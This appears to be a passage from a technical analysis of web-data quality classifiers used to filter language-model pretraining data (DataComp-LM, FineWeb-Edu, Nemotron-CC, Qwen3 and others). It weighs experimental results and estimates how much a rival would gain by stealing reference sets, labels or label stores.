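| Reference set | Contents | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Instructions with answers, and simple explanations from Reddit | 41.0 |
| GPT-3-style mix | Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
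| Wikipedia | Encyclopaedia articles | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for | 34.7 |

The best set led the next by 3.5 points and the worst by 6.3. The GPT-3-style mix, which approximates the examples OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's training data in 2020, was the conventional choice. Using instructions and answers as the standard for a good web page was new.

A classifier trained on poor reference examples may be worse than no classifier. The public RefinedWeb dataset, which was built without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, higher than the results with Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 as the reference set. The comparison is loose because the public dataset comes from a different selection of crawls.

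Part of the winning filter's advantage may come from the tests, many of which ask questions and expect short answers. A filter trained on questions and answers will find more text in that form. DataComp-LM checked whether a model trained on instruction-like web pages would gain less from later instruction training, and found that it did not. Experiments at Apple have since examined what such filters' scores measure.

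### Human judgement as a guide

A developer without the money for these experiments might try to choose a reference set by reading the candidates. Li, Fang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in appendix N of their paper by having people judge the quality of pages from the pool and checking how well different filters agreed with those judgments. A filter's agreement with people was a poor predictor of how good a model trained on the filtered data would be.

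This fits the results for the reference sets. The Wikipedia filter scored 5.3 points lower than the one whose examples included Reddit answers, although most readers would probably call a Wikipedia article better writing than a Reddit answer that explains inflation to a five-year-old. Someone guessing at a competitor's reference set would probably start with encyclopaedias and books, and could discover the mistake only by training models on the filtered data.

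A company that tests twenty reference sets may have all twenty on its servers, and a thief who copied them would also have to find out which one performed best. The record of ablation runs would show this, but without it the thief would have to repeat at least some of the experiments.

### Thresholds

The threshold mattered less than the reference set but still made a clear difference. With OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as the reference set, the CORE score was 41.0 when keeping the top 10% of pages, 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. Even at 20%, this set scored higher than the GPT-3-style mix did at 10%.

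The best percentage of pages to keep depends on the size of the pool. A developer with 57 times as much text as the model needs can keep only a small share, but a developer with a small pool who did the same would have to repeat the same pages many times. In *Fasttext vs BERT*, Marin, a project that develops language models in public, trained classifiers with MMLU questions as the reference set, used them to score FineWeb pages, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the selected text. Keeping the top 20% worked better than keeping the top 10%, the opposite of DataComp-LM's result, though the researchers expect the stricter threshold to win with a larger pool. The BERT classifier also beat fastText in this test, so fastText's success at DataComp-LM may not hold for every reference set.

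A stolen threshold is therefore useful only to someone whose data pool and training length resemble the victim's. The name of a good reference set is more likely to be useful in other projects.

### Extraction and duplicate removal

Li, Fang and colleagues also tested choices in the pipeline code, such as the extractor. At the 1B-1x scale, resiliparse raised CORE from 20.7 to 24.1. Trafilatura, which Hugging Face uses, reached 24.5, but the team chose resiliparse because it runs about eight times as fast.

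DataComp-LM compared two ways of removing duplicates. One used MinHash and then removed long repeated passages. The other used a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which pieces of text have already appeared, with a small risk of false matches. At the 7B-2x scale, their results were within 0.2 points of each other. The team chose the Bloom filter because it was easier to run on more than 10 terabytes of text.

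These gaps come from different scales, so their sizes alone can't rank the choices. The 6.3-point gap between the best and worst reference sets comes from models nearly five times as large as those in the extractor test, trained on nearly five times as much text. At the 1B-1x scale, where DataComp-LM tested both, better extraction added more than the best classifier did, though the rest of the pipeline differed.

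Gowtham and colleagues tested all three choices with models of 1 billion parameters, which makes their results easier to compare.

| Choice | Average scores | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 40.57 to 44.74 | 4.2 |
| Duplicate removal | 47.83 to 49.22 | 1.4 |
| Quality classifier | 49.48 to 53.8 | 4.3 |

The choice of extraction method and the choice of classifier made about the same difference. But nearly all of the extraction gap was between Common Crawl's ready-made text and the three free extractors, which were within 0.8 points of each other. A developer could pick any of the three and get most of the benefit without stealing anything. The classifiers were further apart, so a developer had to know or test which was best to choose well.

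### A reference set written by language models

A large language model wrote much of the reference set, even though using such a set seems to avoid the need for an annotator model. According to its dataset card, OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million instruction and chat samples, most of them synthetic. Many of its component collections contain answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. Reddit users wrote the ELI5 posts, and other users' votes helped select them.

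The winning classifier thus learned partly to find web pages whose wording resembles GPT-4's. No model scored any pages for it, but someone had to pay for GPT-4's answers to create the original collections, which the DataComp-LM team could then use for free. A developer that needed similar examples for another language or a specialised field would have to generate them or find an existing set, and a private collection could be worth stealing for its texts.

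### A secret that fits in one line

mlfoundations lists the classifier on Hugging Face as "openhermes_reddit_eli5_vs_rw_v2_bigram_200k_train.bin". The filename contains nearly the whole training recipe: the two sources of good examples, the rebuilt RefinedWeb as the source of random pages, the use of word pairs, and the 200,000 documents for each class. Someone who saw only this name could download the sources and train a close copy of the 2.39 GB file, since training fastText on this much text takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

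Finding out what to put in that line cost far more. Testing the four reference sets and the two looser thresholds took six runs of 3,700 GPU hours each, or 22,200 hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour, that is about $55,000, not counting the other experiments that led the team to fastText. If the recipe had been a company's secret, an employee could have told it to someone in a few seconds.

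The case for calling this one line the secret is strong, but the line doesn't include the threshold. A recipient who kept the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% would lose 2.3 points. The line is also useful on its own only because both datasets are public. If the company had used its own customers' conversations as reference examples, the thief would have needed those texts too.

A competitor might also find the best reference set independently. Testing the same four sets at the 1B-1x scale would take 960 GPU hours, or about $2,400 at the same price per GPU hour, though smaller runs are a less reliable guide. The stolen line would save a few thousand dollars for a competitor who would have tested instruction data anyway, while one who would have considered only Wikipedia and books would gain the full 3.5 points of CORE.

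Other choices, such as whether to add Wikipedia, books and similar sources to web data, also depend on the reference set. Adding them is common practice, and at the 1B-1x scale it raised the CORE scores of three datasets, including RefinedWeb, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. But it lowered the score of DataComp-LM's own filtered dataset from 31.1 to 29.9. A thief who filtered data with the stolen classifier and then added these sources would have lost part of the gain.

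A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered dataset, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. By mid-2024, a small developer could use the published recipe to come close to Meta's result on this test without stealing any of Meta's data work.

### What the classifier misses

A classifier trained on questions and answers undervalues other kinds of good text. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier built with the DataComp-LM recipe gave very low scores to well-formed news articles and other text that isn't in a question-and-answer style.

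It also discards too much text about programming, according to Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*. They compared it with a method that selects pages for variety. Their method converts each page into an embedding and gives it this score:

score = Σ *z*ᵢ² / (*σ*ᵢ² + *λ*)

Each *i* is one direction in embedding space, which corresponds roughly to a kind of content. The page's share of that content is *z*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢ² measures how common that content already is among the selected pages, and *λ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A page scores highly if it contains a lot of something that the selection lacks. The DataComp-LM classifier does nearly the reverse, since it scores pages higher if they resemble a fixed set of examples.

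Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, combining program code with web pages selected by one method or the other. The models predicted code less well when the DataComp-LM classifier had selected the web pages. Ma's and Seo's groups were both presenting their own filters, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in this one. But the finding is consistent with the DataComp-LM team's decision to add separate code and mathematics data when training its largest model.

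### How later datasets use it

According to mlfoundations' model card, the classifier is free for commercial use under the MIT licence. Later projects have reused both the file and the idea behind it. *MiniCPM4* describes a fastText classifier whose reference set also includes OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. Its developers added educational materials, textbook-style text written by language models, and pages that a language model had scored above 4. They took their random pages from several public datasets, including FineWeb and C4. There is also a Chinese set.

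The Allen Institute kept the method for its own classifier but replaced the single threshold. Under the original rule, a page that barely makes the top 10% counts as much as the best page in the pool. *Olmo 3* instead describes a curve for each topic that sets how often to repeat pages of a given quality. The developers discard the bottom 40% of each topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times. The number of repeats for pages between two percentiles is the average height of the curve between them.

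Other researchers use the classifier to measure web content. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes scoring pages with ten fastText classifiers, including DataComp-LM's, and taking the median for each website. To save compute, the researchers replaced Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu classifier with a fastText imitation that was about as accurate.

By late 2026, at least one private classifier was clearly better than DataComp-LM's free one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an in-house classifier with DataComp-LM's on the same English web pages. The developers divided the pages into quality tiers by each classifier's scores, repeated the tiers on the same schedule for both, and trained models of several sizes. On general web text, the in-house classifier was on average 1.35 times as compute-efficient, so a developer using it could reach the same result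 with about 26% less computing.

The Beam developers also trained a fastText model on the labels behind their in-house classifier. It agreed with their quality judgements better than the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers did, though not as well as the in-house model. Much of the improvement in agreement therefore came from the labels, and a thief who took only the labels could train a fastText classifier that kept part of that improvement. It is less certain that this classifier would also save computing, because agreement with quality judgements predicted training results poorly in the DataComp-LM study.

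## Nemotron-CC and the same pages scored by other models

If much of a classifier's value comes from its labels, the gain from stealing those labels depends on how well another model's labels would work. The chip company NVIDIA ended up testing this because of a licence. In December 2024 it released Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from 99 crawls. Su, Kong and colleagues explain in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) that existing filtered datasets were too small for very long training runs. About 80% of the text in both FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM dataset is near-duplicate. That leaves roughly 0.2 trillion distinct tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DataComp-LM, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens.

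NVIDIA planned to find more good pages by combining several classifiers. One would score educational value, but NVIDIA could not use Hugging Face's classifier.

### The licence on Llama 3's output

Hugging Face trained its classifier on scores written by Llama 3. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbid using any part of the models, including their answers, to train another AI model, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allows this if developers credit Llama and put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

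It isn't clear whether the older ban covers a language model trained on filtered pages, since its training data doesn't include Llama's answers, only pages picked by a classifier that learned from them. NVIDIA avoided the question by replacing the labels. It had Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and its own Nemotron-4-340B score the same 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on each set of scores, using the same method and embedding model as Hugging Face.

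The three classifiers therefore differ mainly in which model wrote their labels. NVIDIA calls their implementations "almost identical" in its data toolkit's documentation (*nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*), and a user can switch between them by changing a name.

### What changed with the labels

To compare classifiers, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using the pages each classifier rated as high quality in 13 crawls. English web text made up 73% of the training data. The other 27%, which included books, papers and code, was the same in every run.

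| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tests | Same average without SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (Llama 3 labels) | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral labels | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Nemotron labels | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| DataComp-LM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Ensemble of the last three | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. The models for DataComp-LM and the Nemotron labels scored 33.9% and 34.3%, while the other three scored about 46%. The low scores probably reflect a problem in the evaluation rather than a real weakness, because another NVIDIA model, trained on the finished DataComp-LM dataset, scored 45.6%. Without SIQA, the Nemotron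 labels move from last place to third, ahead of Llama's, and DataComp-LM moves from third to first.

Even without this problem, the differences would be hard to interpret because NVIDIA trained each model only once. According to *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), a change in the data should raise scores by more than the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. Measuring that variation requires repeating the runs, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes as too expensive for large models. One of NVIDIA's runs took about 40 hours on 1,024 H100 chips.

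Smaller models give a rough idea of the variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25. For the difference between two single runs, this becomes:

√2 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35

Two identical recipes would then usually score within about 0.7 points of each other. If the same holds for NVIDIA's models, the 0.1-point gap between the Mixtral and Nemotron labels and the ensemble's 0.4-point lead over FineWeb-Edu are both small enough to be noise.

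Llama's labels beat Mixtral's by 0.9 points, slightly more than luck would usually produce. Most of that lead comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, on which the Mixtral-label model scored 46.9% and the FineWeb-Edu model 53.6%. Scores on that test vary more than the average does. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), they ranged from 63.1% to 64.8% across three runs that differed only in the last tenth of training, while the average over ten tests stayed within 0.2 points. But 6.7 points is a large gap, and the Mixtral-label model also had the lowest MMLU score. Mixtral's labels were probably a little worse than Llama's, and Nemotron's were probably about as good as Llama's.

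None of the replacements did badly. Another 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, trained on Common Crawl text that included low-quality pages, averaged 54.6 on the same nine tests and scored 48.2 on MMLU. The comparison is loose because the pages were selected differently, but it suggests that filtering with any of these labels helps much more than choosing the best annotator model. A thief who stole Llama's labels instead of having Mixtral write new ones would probably have gained at most a point or two and saved the small cost of scoring the pages.

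This result applies to a rival who already knows what to ask the models to score. All three annotator models judged the same pages for educational value on the same scale, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a rival has to guess the scoring prompt.

A threshold may not carry over between classifiers either. The classifier trained on Nemotron's labels rated 14% of the tokens as high quality, compared with 8% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. A developer who switched from FineWeb-Edu's labels to Nemotron's and kept the same threshold would get a much larger dataset.

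### Different pages, similar scores

NVIDIA also checked how often the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers choose the same pages. In one crawl from 2021, 11.4 million pages received a high-quality rating from at least one classifier, but only 10.1% received one from both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4%, and DataComp-LM's alone chose 54.4%, so DataComp-LM's classifier would reject more than three quarters of FineWeb-Edu's choices.

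That is not much more agreement than chance would produce. If the classifiers chose 8% and 11% of the pages in this crawl, as they did overall, they would agree by chance on about 5% of the pages that either chose.

The most frequent websites reflect how the two classifiers were trained. FineWeb-Edu's include *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, an online dictionary and NASA, while DataComp-LM's include the blogging site LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a fan fiction archive. Their lists of the thousand most frequent websites have 368 in common.

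Yet the resulting models scored 55.4 and 56.0 on MMLU. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school science questions and the DataComp-LM model on everyday common sense, but neither was clearly better overall. A company's classifier can therefore work well without finding every good page on the web, and a rival can train a similar model using a classifier that chooses different pages.

### Taking the highest of three scores

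Because the classifiers choose such different pages, NVIDIA combined three of them: the ones with Mixtral and Nemotron labels and DataComp-LM's. Their raw scores are on different scales, so the pipeline first ranks all pages by each classifier and divides each ranking into 20 equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19. Bucket 19 contains the top 5%. A page's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers:

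final score = max(*b*Mixtral, *b*Nemotron, *b*DataComp-LM)

Suppose a blog post explains how to adjust bicycle brakes. The classifier trained on Mixtral labels ranks it above 62% of all pages, which puts it in bucket 12. The one trained on Nemotron labels ranks it above 71%, in bucket 14. The post isn't school material, but it reads like a helpful answer on Reddit, so DataComp-LM's classifier ranks it above 96%, in bucket 19. The final score is the highest of the three, 19, rather than their average, 15, so the post is grouped with the best pages in the dataset.

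This rule lets in many more pages. Bucket 19 would hold 5% of the pages if the three classifiers always agreed, and 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, if they were unrelated. In NVIDIA's dataset it holds 12.6% of the tokens, which is close to the unrelated case, though a share of tokens is not quite the same as a share of pages. The top two buckets together hold about 24%, so they are probably what NVIDIA counted as the ensemble's 25% of high-quality text.

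The larger share is the ensemble's main advantage, since its test scores about matched those of the best single classifiers. In the 13 crawls, the FineWeb-Edu classifier found only 80 billion high-quality tokens. Earlier research that Su and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text, so repeating such a small selection has limited benefit.

A thief who copied the three classifiers would still have to reproduce the buckets, using either 19 cut-off scores for each classifier (57 in all) or a new ranking of the thief's own pages. The rule of taking the maximum can be written in one line of code.

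### Testing what each bucket is worth

The bucket numbers reflect how the classifiers rank pages, but not how much a model learns from them. Bucket 15 might be nearly as useful as bucket 19, or no better than bucket 8. NVIDIA tested how useful the buckets were by training on them.

Nemotron-CC started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen 900 billion tokens and was about 70% of the way through its training. For each of the 20 buckets, it trained a copy of this model on another 50 billion tokens. The bucket supplied 34% of these, or 17 billion, and the rest had the same mix as before so that the data didn't change too abruptly. Because the model was already partly trained, all 20 tests together took about as much compute as one full run.

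Bucket 19 did far better than any other, while buckets 12 to 18 differed only slightly. NVIDIA used these results to group the buckets into five levels.

| Level | Buckets | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 billion | 12.6% |
| Medium-High | 18 | 504 billion | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 2,023 billion | 46.2% |
| Medium-Low | 7 to 11 | 894 billion | 20.4% |
| Low | 0 to 6 | 402 billion | 9.2% |

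Bucket 18 has its own level, but its result was close to bucket 12's, so the evidence for separating Medium-High from Medium is thin. There is much stronger evidence for separating bucket 19 from the buckets below it.

The levels determined how NVIDIA used each page. Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model, rewrote Low pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It turned High pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts, so that NVIDIA could train on new versions instead of repeating the originals more times. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, NVIDIA used Medium, Medium-High and High web text for the first 9 trillion and only High web text for the last 6 trillion. The resulting model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Across all ten tests, it scored 0.5 points higher on average.

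A thief who had only the classifier weights would not know the short list of levels. Ordinary pipeline code wouldn't contain it unless someone had written the results into a settings file. The thief would have to repeat the tests or guess, and a natural guess, that usefulness rises steadily with the score, would be wrong for buckets 12 to 18.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise used training runs alongside checks that took less compute. The checks measured agreement with a small set of hand-picked pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, and with a judge model's ranking of about 100 documents.

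### A new extractor and fewer rules

NVIDIA tested its pipeline code with models of the same size. It compared trafilatura with another free extractor, jusText. It also tried leaving out the hand-written rules and a filter that removes pages unlike Wikipedia and books. For this test only, it used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to decide which pages were high quality.

| Pipeline | All tokens | High-quality tokens | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
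|---|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura, rules for all pages | 994 billion | 80 billion | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| jusText, rules for all pages | 1,380 billion | 104 billion | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, no rules | 1,804 billion | 127 billion | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| jusText, rules for low-scoring pages only | not given | 127 billion | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Changing the extractor and dropping the rules gave 57.4% more high-quality tokens, with little effect on test scores. The rules had been removing 18.1% of the high-quality tokens extracted with jusText. NVIDIA then applied the rules only to low-scoring pages, which raised MMLU from 55.5 to 57.5. The average of the other tests rose by 0.3, and these are again single runs, so the increase in high-quality tokens is better established than the improvement in test scores.

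A pipeline can exempt good pages from the rules only if it runs the classifier first. A thief who added a stolen classifier to the end of an ordinary pipeline would lose any good pages the rules removed before the classifier could score them.

The eight tests are the same as in the last column of the classifier comparison, so the two sets of results are comparable. Changing the extractor and rules moved MMLU by up to 3.4 points and the average by 0.6. Changing the annotator model moved MMLU by up to 2.2 points and the average by 1.4. Neither change clearly mattered more.

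Both effects are small next to another difference in NVIDIA's results. Its model trained on Hugging Face's finished FineWeb-Edu dataset scored 42.9 on MMLU, 12.5 points below its model trained on NVIDIA's own pages sorted by the same classifier. That gap is more than five times the largest one between annotator models. NVIDIA did not isolate the cause. Its 13 crawls all date from 2019 to 2023, while FineWeb-Edu goes back to 2013, and NVIDIA removed duplicates across all crawls, while Hugging Face removed them within each one. The mix of high- and low-scoring pages may also have differed. The same classifier weights therefore gave very different results in two data pipelines.

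### Nemotron data up to 2026

NVIDIA has published most of what a thief could want from this pipeline. It released the classifier weights with the dataset and later added the code to its open toolkit, as it announced in *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining*. Under the 2026 instructions in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, the pipeline still scores pages with the ensemble, sorts them into 20 buckets, and sends buckets 18 and 19 to a language model for rewriting.

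The second version of the dataset came out in August 2025 with eight more crawls, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did some of the rewriting. Licences remained an issue even after NVIDIA had replaced Llama's scores. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, models trained on the collection may be subject to the terms of Qwen and of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models had written some of the text.

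Version 2.1 followed in December 2025. To find more good text, NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and selected the best with the same classifiers, which had been trained on ordinary English web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that some advertisements and everyday conversations received high scores. The developers noticed this only after they had started training a model on the data. Before releasing the dataset, they had a language model recheck the translated pages, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test results.

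The classifiers also misjudge ordinary web pages. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a tool for rating documents on several qualities at once, describes a check of 10,000 documents from each of the five levels. Higher levels were better on average, but even the High level contained marketing, incomplete pages and pages with little information. NVIDIA's rule of taking the highest score may contribute, because one classifier's mistake is enough to lift a page into the top level.

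Despite these flaws, NVIDIA kept the levels for its largest models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes dividing web text by the same scheme, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered web pages and rewritten versions of them made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 9 trillion in all. The labels behind the filter came from models released in 2024, so a set of labels can evidently stay useful for years. This makes the labels more valuable to a thief but also gives rivals more time to build their own.

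Other developers can use NVIDIA's quality levels without running a classifier, because the published dataset is already sorted by level. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists a training mix that repeats the High pages three times, uses the Medium-High pages once and leaves out all 2 trillion tokens of Medium pages.

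## What Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba disclose about their labels

Anyone can download the classifiers from Hugging Face, the DataComp-LM team and NVIDIA. Most commercial developers describe theirs in a technical report but keep the weights and labels private. A rival trying to rebuild one of these private classifiers has only the report to go on, so stealing the weights or labels is worth more if the report omits something that is hard to work out.

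### GPT-4 and the Python files

Microsoft trained a classifier on model-written labels a year before FineWeb-Edu. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues used this method for phi-1, a small model that writes Python functions (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023). They started with over 35 million Python files and samples, about 35 billion tokens, from The Stack, a public code collection, and the question-and-answer site StackOverflow. Much of this code taught little about programming. Some files made no sense without other files, and others only defined constants or set up buttons and menus.

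GPT-4 graded about 100,000 of the files for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A public code model, CodeGen, then turned each file into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a random forest learned to predict GPT-4's grade from it. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens, or 17% of the total.

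The team tested models of 350 million parameters on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.19% |
| Filtered code | 17.68% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.12% |
| The same, followed by synthetic exercises | 45% |

The filter's gain of 5.5 points means that the model solved 29 problems instead of 20. On a test this short, each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so luck may account for part of the gain. But the model trained on filtered code also needed only 36,000 training steps, compared with 96,000 for the model trained on unfiltered code.

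The exercises, under 180 million tokens written by GPT-3.5, added about 25 points, far more than the filter did. Microsoft left out some details of how it generated the synthetic data "for proprietary reasons". It described the labelling almost completely, but didn't publish the labels, the grading scale or the threshold. A rival could still have had GPT-4 grade another 100,000 files, or about 100 million tokens at roughly 1,000 tokens per file.

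### Llama 2's judgements of web pages

Meta used both kinds of classifier for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One was a fastText model that recognised pages Wikipedia might cite. For the other, Meta described what it wanted and asked Llama 2's chat model whether each page in a training set met that description. Meta then used the answers to train classifiers based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. To save compute, Meta scored the pages with DistilRoberta, a compressed version of RoBERTa.

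Meta also trained separate classifiers for code and for reasoning on Llama 2's labels. It adjusted the prompts to find pages with mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, or code mixed with explanation. A Llama 2-based classifier ranked pages in other languages. Another classifier sorted pages by the type of information they contained, so that Meta could reduce overrepresented subjects such as arts and entertainment. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages.

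Meta doesn't say how many pages Llama 2 judged, how the description was worded, what thresholds it used or how many pages the filters removed. It tested various filter configurations but gives no results. It is more specific about removing duplicates. It deletes any line that appears more than six times in a group of 30 million documents, and it removes near-duplicate pages across its entire dataset. Doing so across an entire dataset barely helped in Hugging Face's tests, so even a setting that Meta discloses exactly may not suit another pipeline.

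Llama 2 and DistilRoberta were both public, so a rival who wanted Meta's filter could download the models but would lack the prompts, the thresholds and the test results. Penedo and colleagues had published an alternative to Meta's prompt, along with 460,000 scores, a month before Meta's report.

### Qwen3's labels for 30 trillion tokens

Alibaba went further and labelled most of its training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens for attributes including educational value, field, domain and safety. The whole pretraining set had 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages.

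Other developers had mostly chosen their data mix by source or by domain. They might, for example, use an encyclopaedia three times and a forum only once. Alibaba chose its mix document by document. With labels on every page, a developer can repeat a forum thread that explains a chemical reaction well and drop the small talk from the same forum. In simplified form, the number of times a document appears in training is a function of its labels:

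repeats = *r*(educational value, field, domain, safety)

The labels don't determine *r*. With five levels of educational value, 20 fields and ten domains, for example, there would be 1,000 combinations even before counting safety labels, and someone would have to decide how often to use each. Alibaba chose those frequencies through what it calls extensive experiments on small models.

Alibaba covers all of this in a single paragraph of the Qwen3 report. It doesn't give the scales, the number of experiments or the resulting mix, and it doesn't name the model that produced the labels. It does name the Qwen2.5 models that extracted text from PDFs and wrote synthetic data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also lists Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B among the models that labelled the training data for Qwen3Guard, which checks chatbot conversations for unsafe content. Alibaba may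 therefore have deliberately left the labelling model out of the Qwen3 report, or it may simply have kept the paragraph short.

### Stealing a label store instead of a sample

A thief with half a million labels still has to train a classifier and run it on every page in the candidate pool. A label store already holds labels for the whole corpus, so its owner can look up a page's label instead of scoring the page, and can try a new threshold or data mix with a database query.

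The store is also much larger. At about 1,000 tokens per document, 30 trillion tokens is 30 billion documents. If each record is the same size as in the earlier 25-megabyte estimate for FineWeb-Edu's identifiers and scores, the store would be about 1.6 terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours, compared with less than a second for the sample. With the documents' text included, the store would be over 100 terabytes and take more than ten days to copy.

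A thief who steals labels without the text can use them only by finding the matching documents. That is easy for Common Crawl pages if the labels are stored with web addresses and crawl dates. It may be impossible for pages from a private crawl, licensed books, or PDFs that the developer converted with its own software. Alibaba's trillions of tokens of PDF text, for example, would be hard to match to anything public. A thief could immediately use half a million labels stored with their pages.

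The labels in a store are probably less accurate too. A small classifier usually writes them and adds its own mistakes, such as the good pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier misses. A thief who wanted to score newer crawls would have to train a new classifier on the store, and it would learn those mistakes. A small sample labelled by the large model could be better for training than billions of labels written by the small classifier.

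*Edu-QuRating* (2026) gives an idea of what it costs to create such a store. It used about 2,300 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to score 322 million documents with a classifier built on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. At the same rate, 30 billion documents would take about 214,000 hours, or $535,000 at the $2.50 per hour assumed earlier. A classifier as small as FineWeb-Edu's would need roughly 12,000 hours, or $30,000. Either sum is small for a company that trains on 36 trillion tokens, but the larger one could be too much for a university group.

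Free alternatives also exist. *propella-1* comes with over three billion document annotations, about a tenth of the estimated size of Alibaba's store, under licences that allow commercial use. The annotations cover 18 properties, such as reasoning depth, audience and geographic relevance. They describe documents in public datasets, so a developer can easily match them to the text.

A filter built to remove harmful documents can also be used to find them, so some labels are dangerous for a reason unrelated to training a better model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, tested at Anthropic.

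A label store doesn't contain the function *r*. A thief who copied Alibaba's labels would know which documents were about chemistry and which were educational, but not how many educational chemistry documents to use. If the thief also copied the finished training mix, they could count how often each combination of labels appears and recover *r* without running any experiments.

### Reports from 2026

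The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Reflection AI, gives the most detailed recent account. It describes a store of 97 billion web documents, each with classifier scores and simple measurements of the text. To build its quality classifier, Reflection had a large model label several hundred thousand documents as good or bad. The company calls this model only "a strong LLM" and doesn't publish the prompt.

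Reflection does explain how it checked this annotator. It refined the annotator mainly on other examples, then tested the final version on a small set of pages that people had chosen as clearly good or clearly bad. It measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The final value was 0.82. If half the pages were good, making chance agreement 50%, this would mean the model and the people agreed on 91% of all the pages.

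Reflection also used an earlier internal classifier to help choose which documents to label from a sample of 522 million. The best selection followed the natural mix of the web but included more documents in rare formats and more with middling or high scores. In a purely random sample, such as Hugging Face's, most pages are obviously poor, so most of the annotator's labels go to easy cases.

The detailed results show roughly how much of the in-house classifier's advantage comes from its labels. The first two rows below use AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last row is a rank correlation, where guessing gives 0.

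| Test | DataComp-LM (fastText) | FineWeb-Edu | Beam labels (fastText) | Beam labels (in-house classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the annotator on ordinary pages | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Agreement with people on hand-picked pages | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with another model's ranking | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The first and third classifiers are both fastText models, so the difference between them comes mainly from their training examples. On ordinary pages, better examples account for 72% of the improvement from DataComp-LM's classifier to Beam's best one. But the annotator that wrote Beam's labels also set the correct answers for this test, which favours any classifier trained on those labels. On the hand-picked pages, better examples account for only 37% of the improvement, and the rest comes from replacing fastText with the in-house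 classifier. A thief with the labels could train a stronger model than fastText and might gain much of the remaining improvement, since the in-house classifier learned from the same labels.

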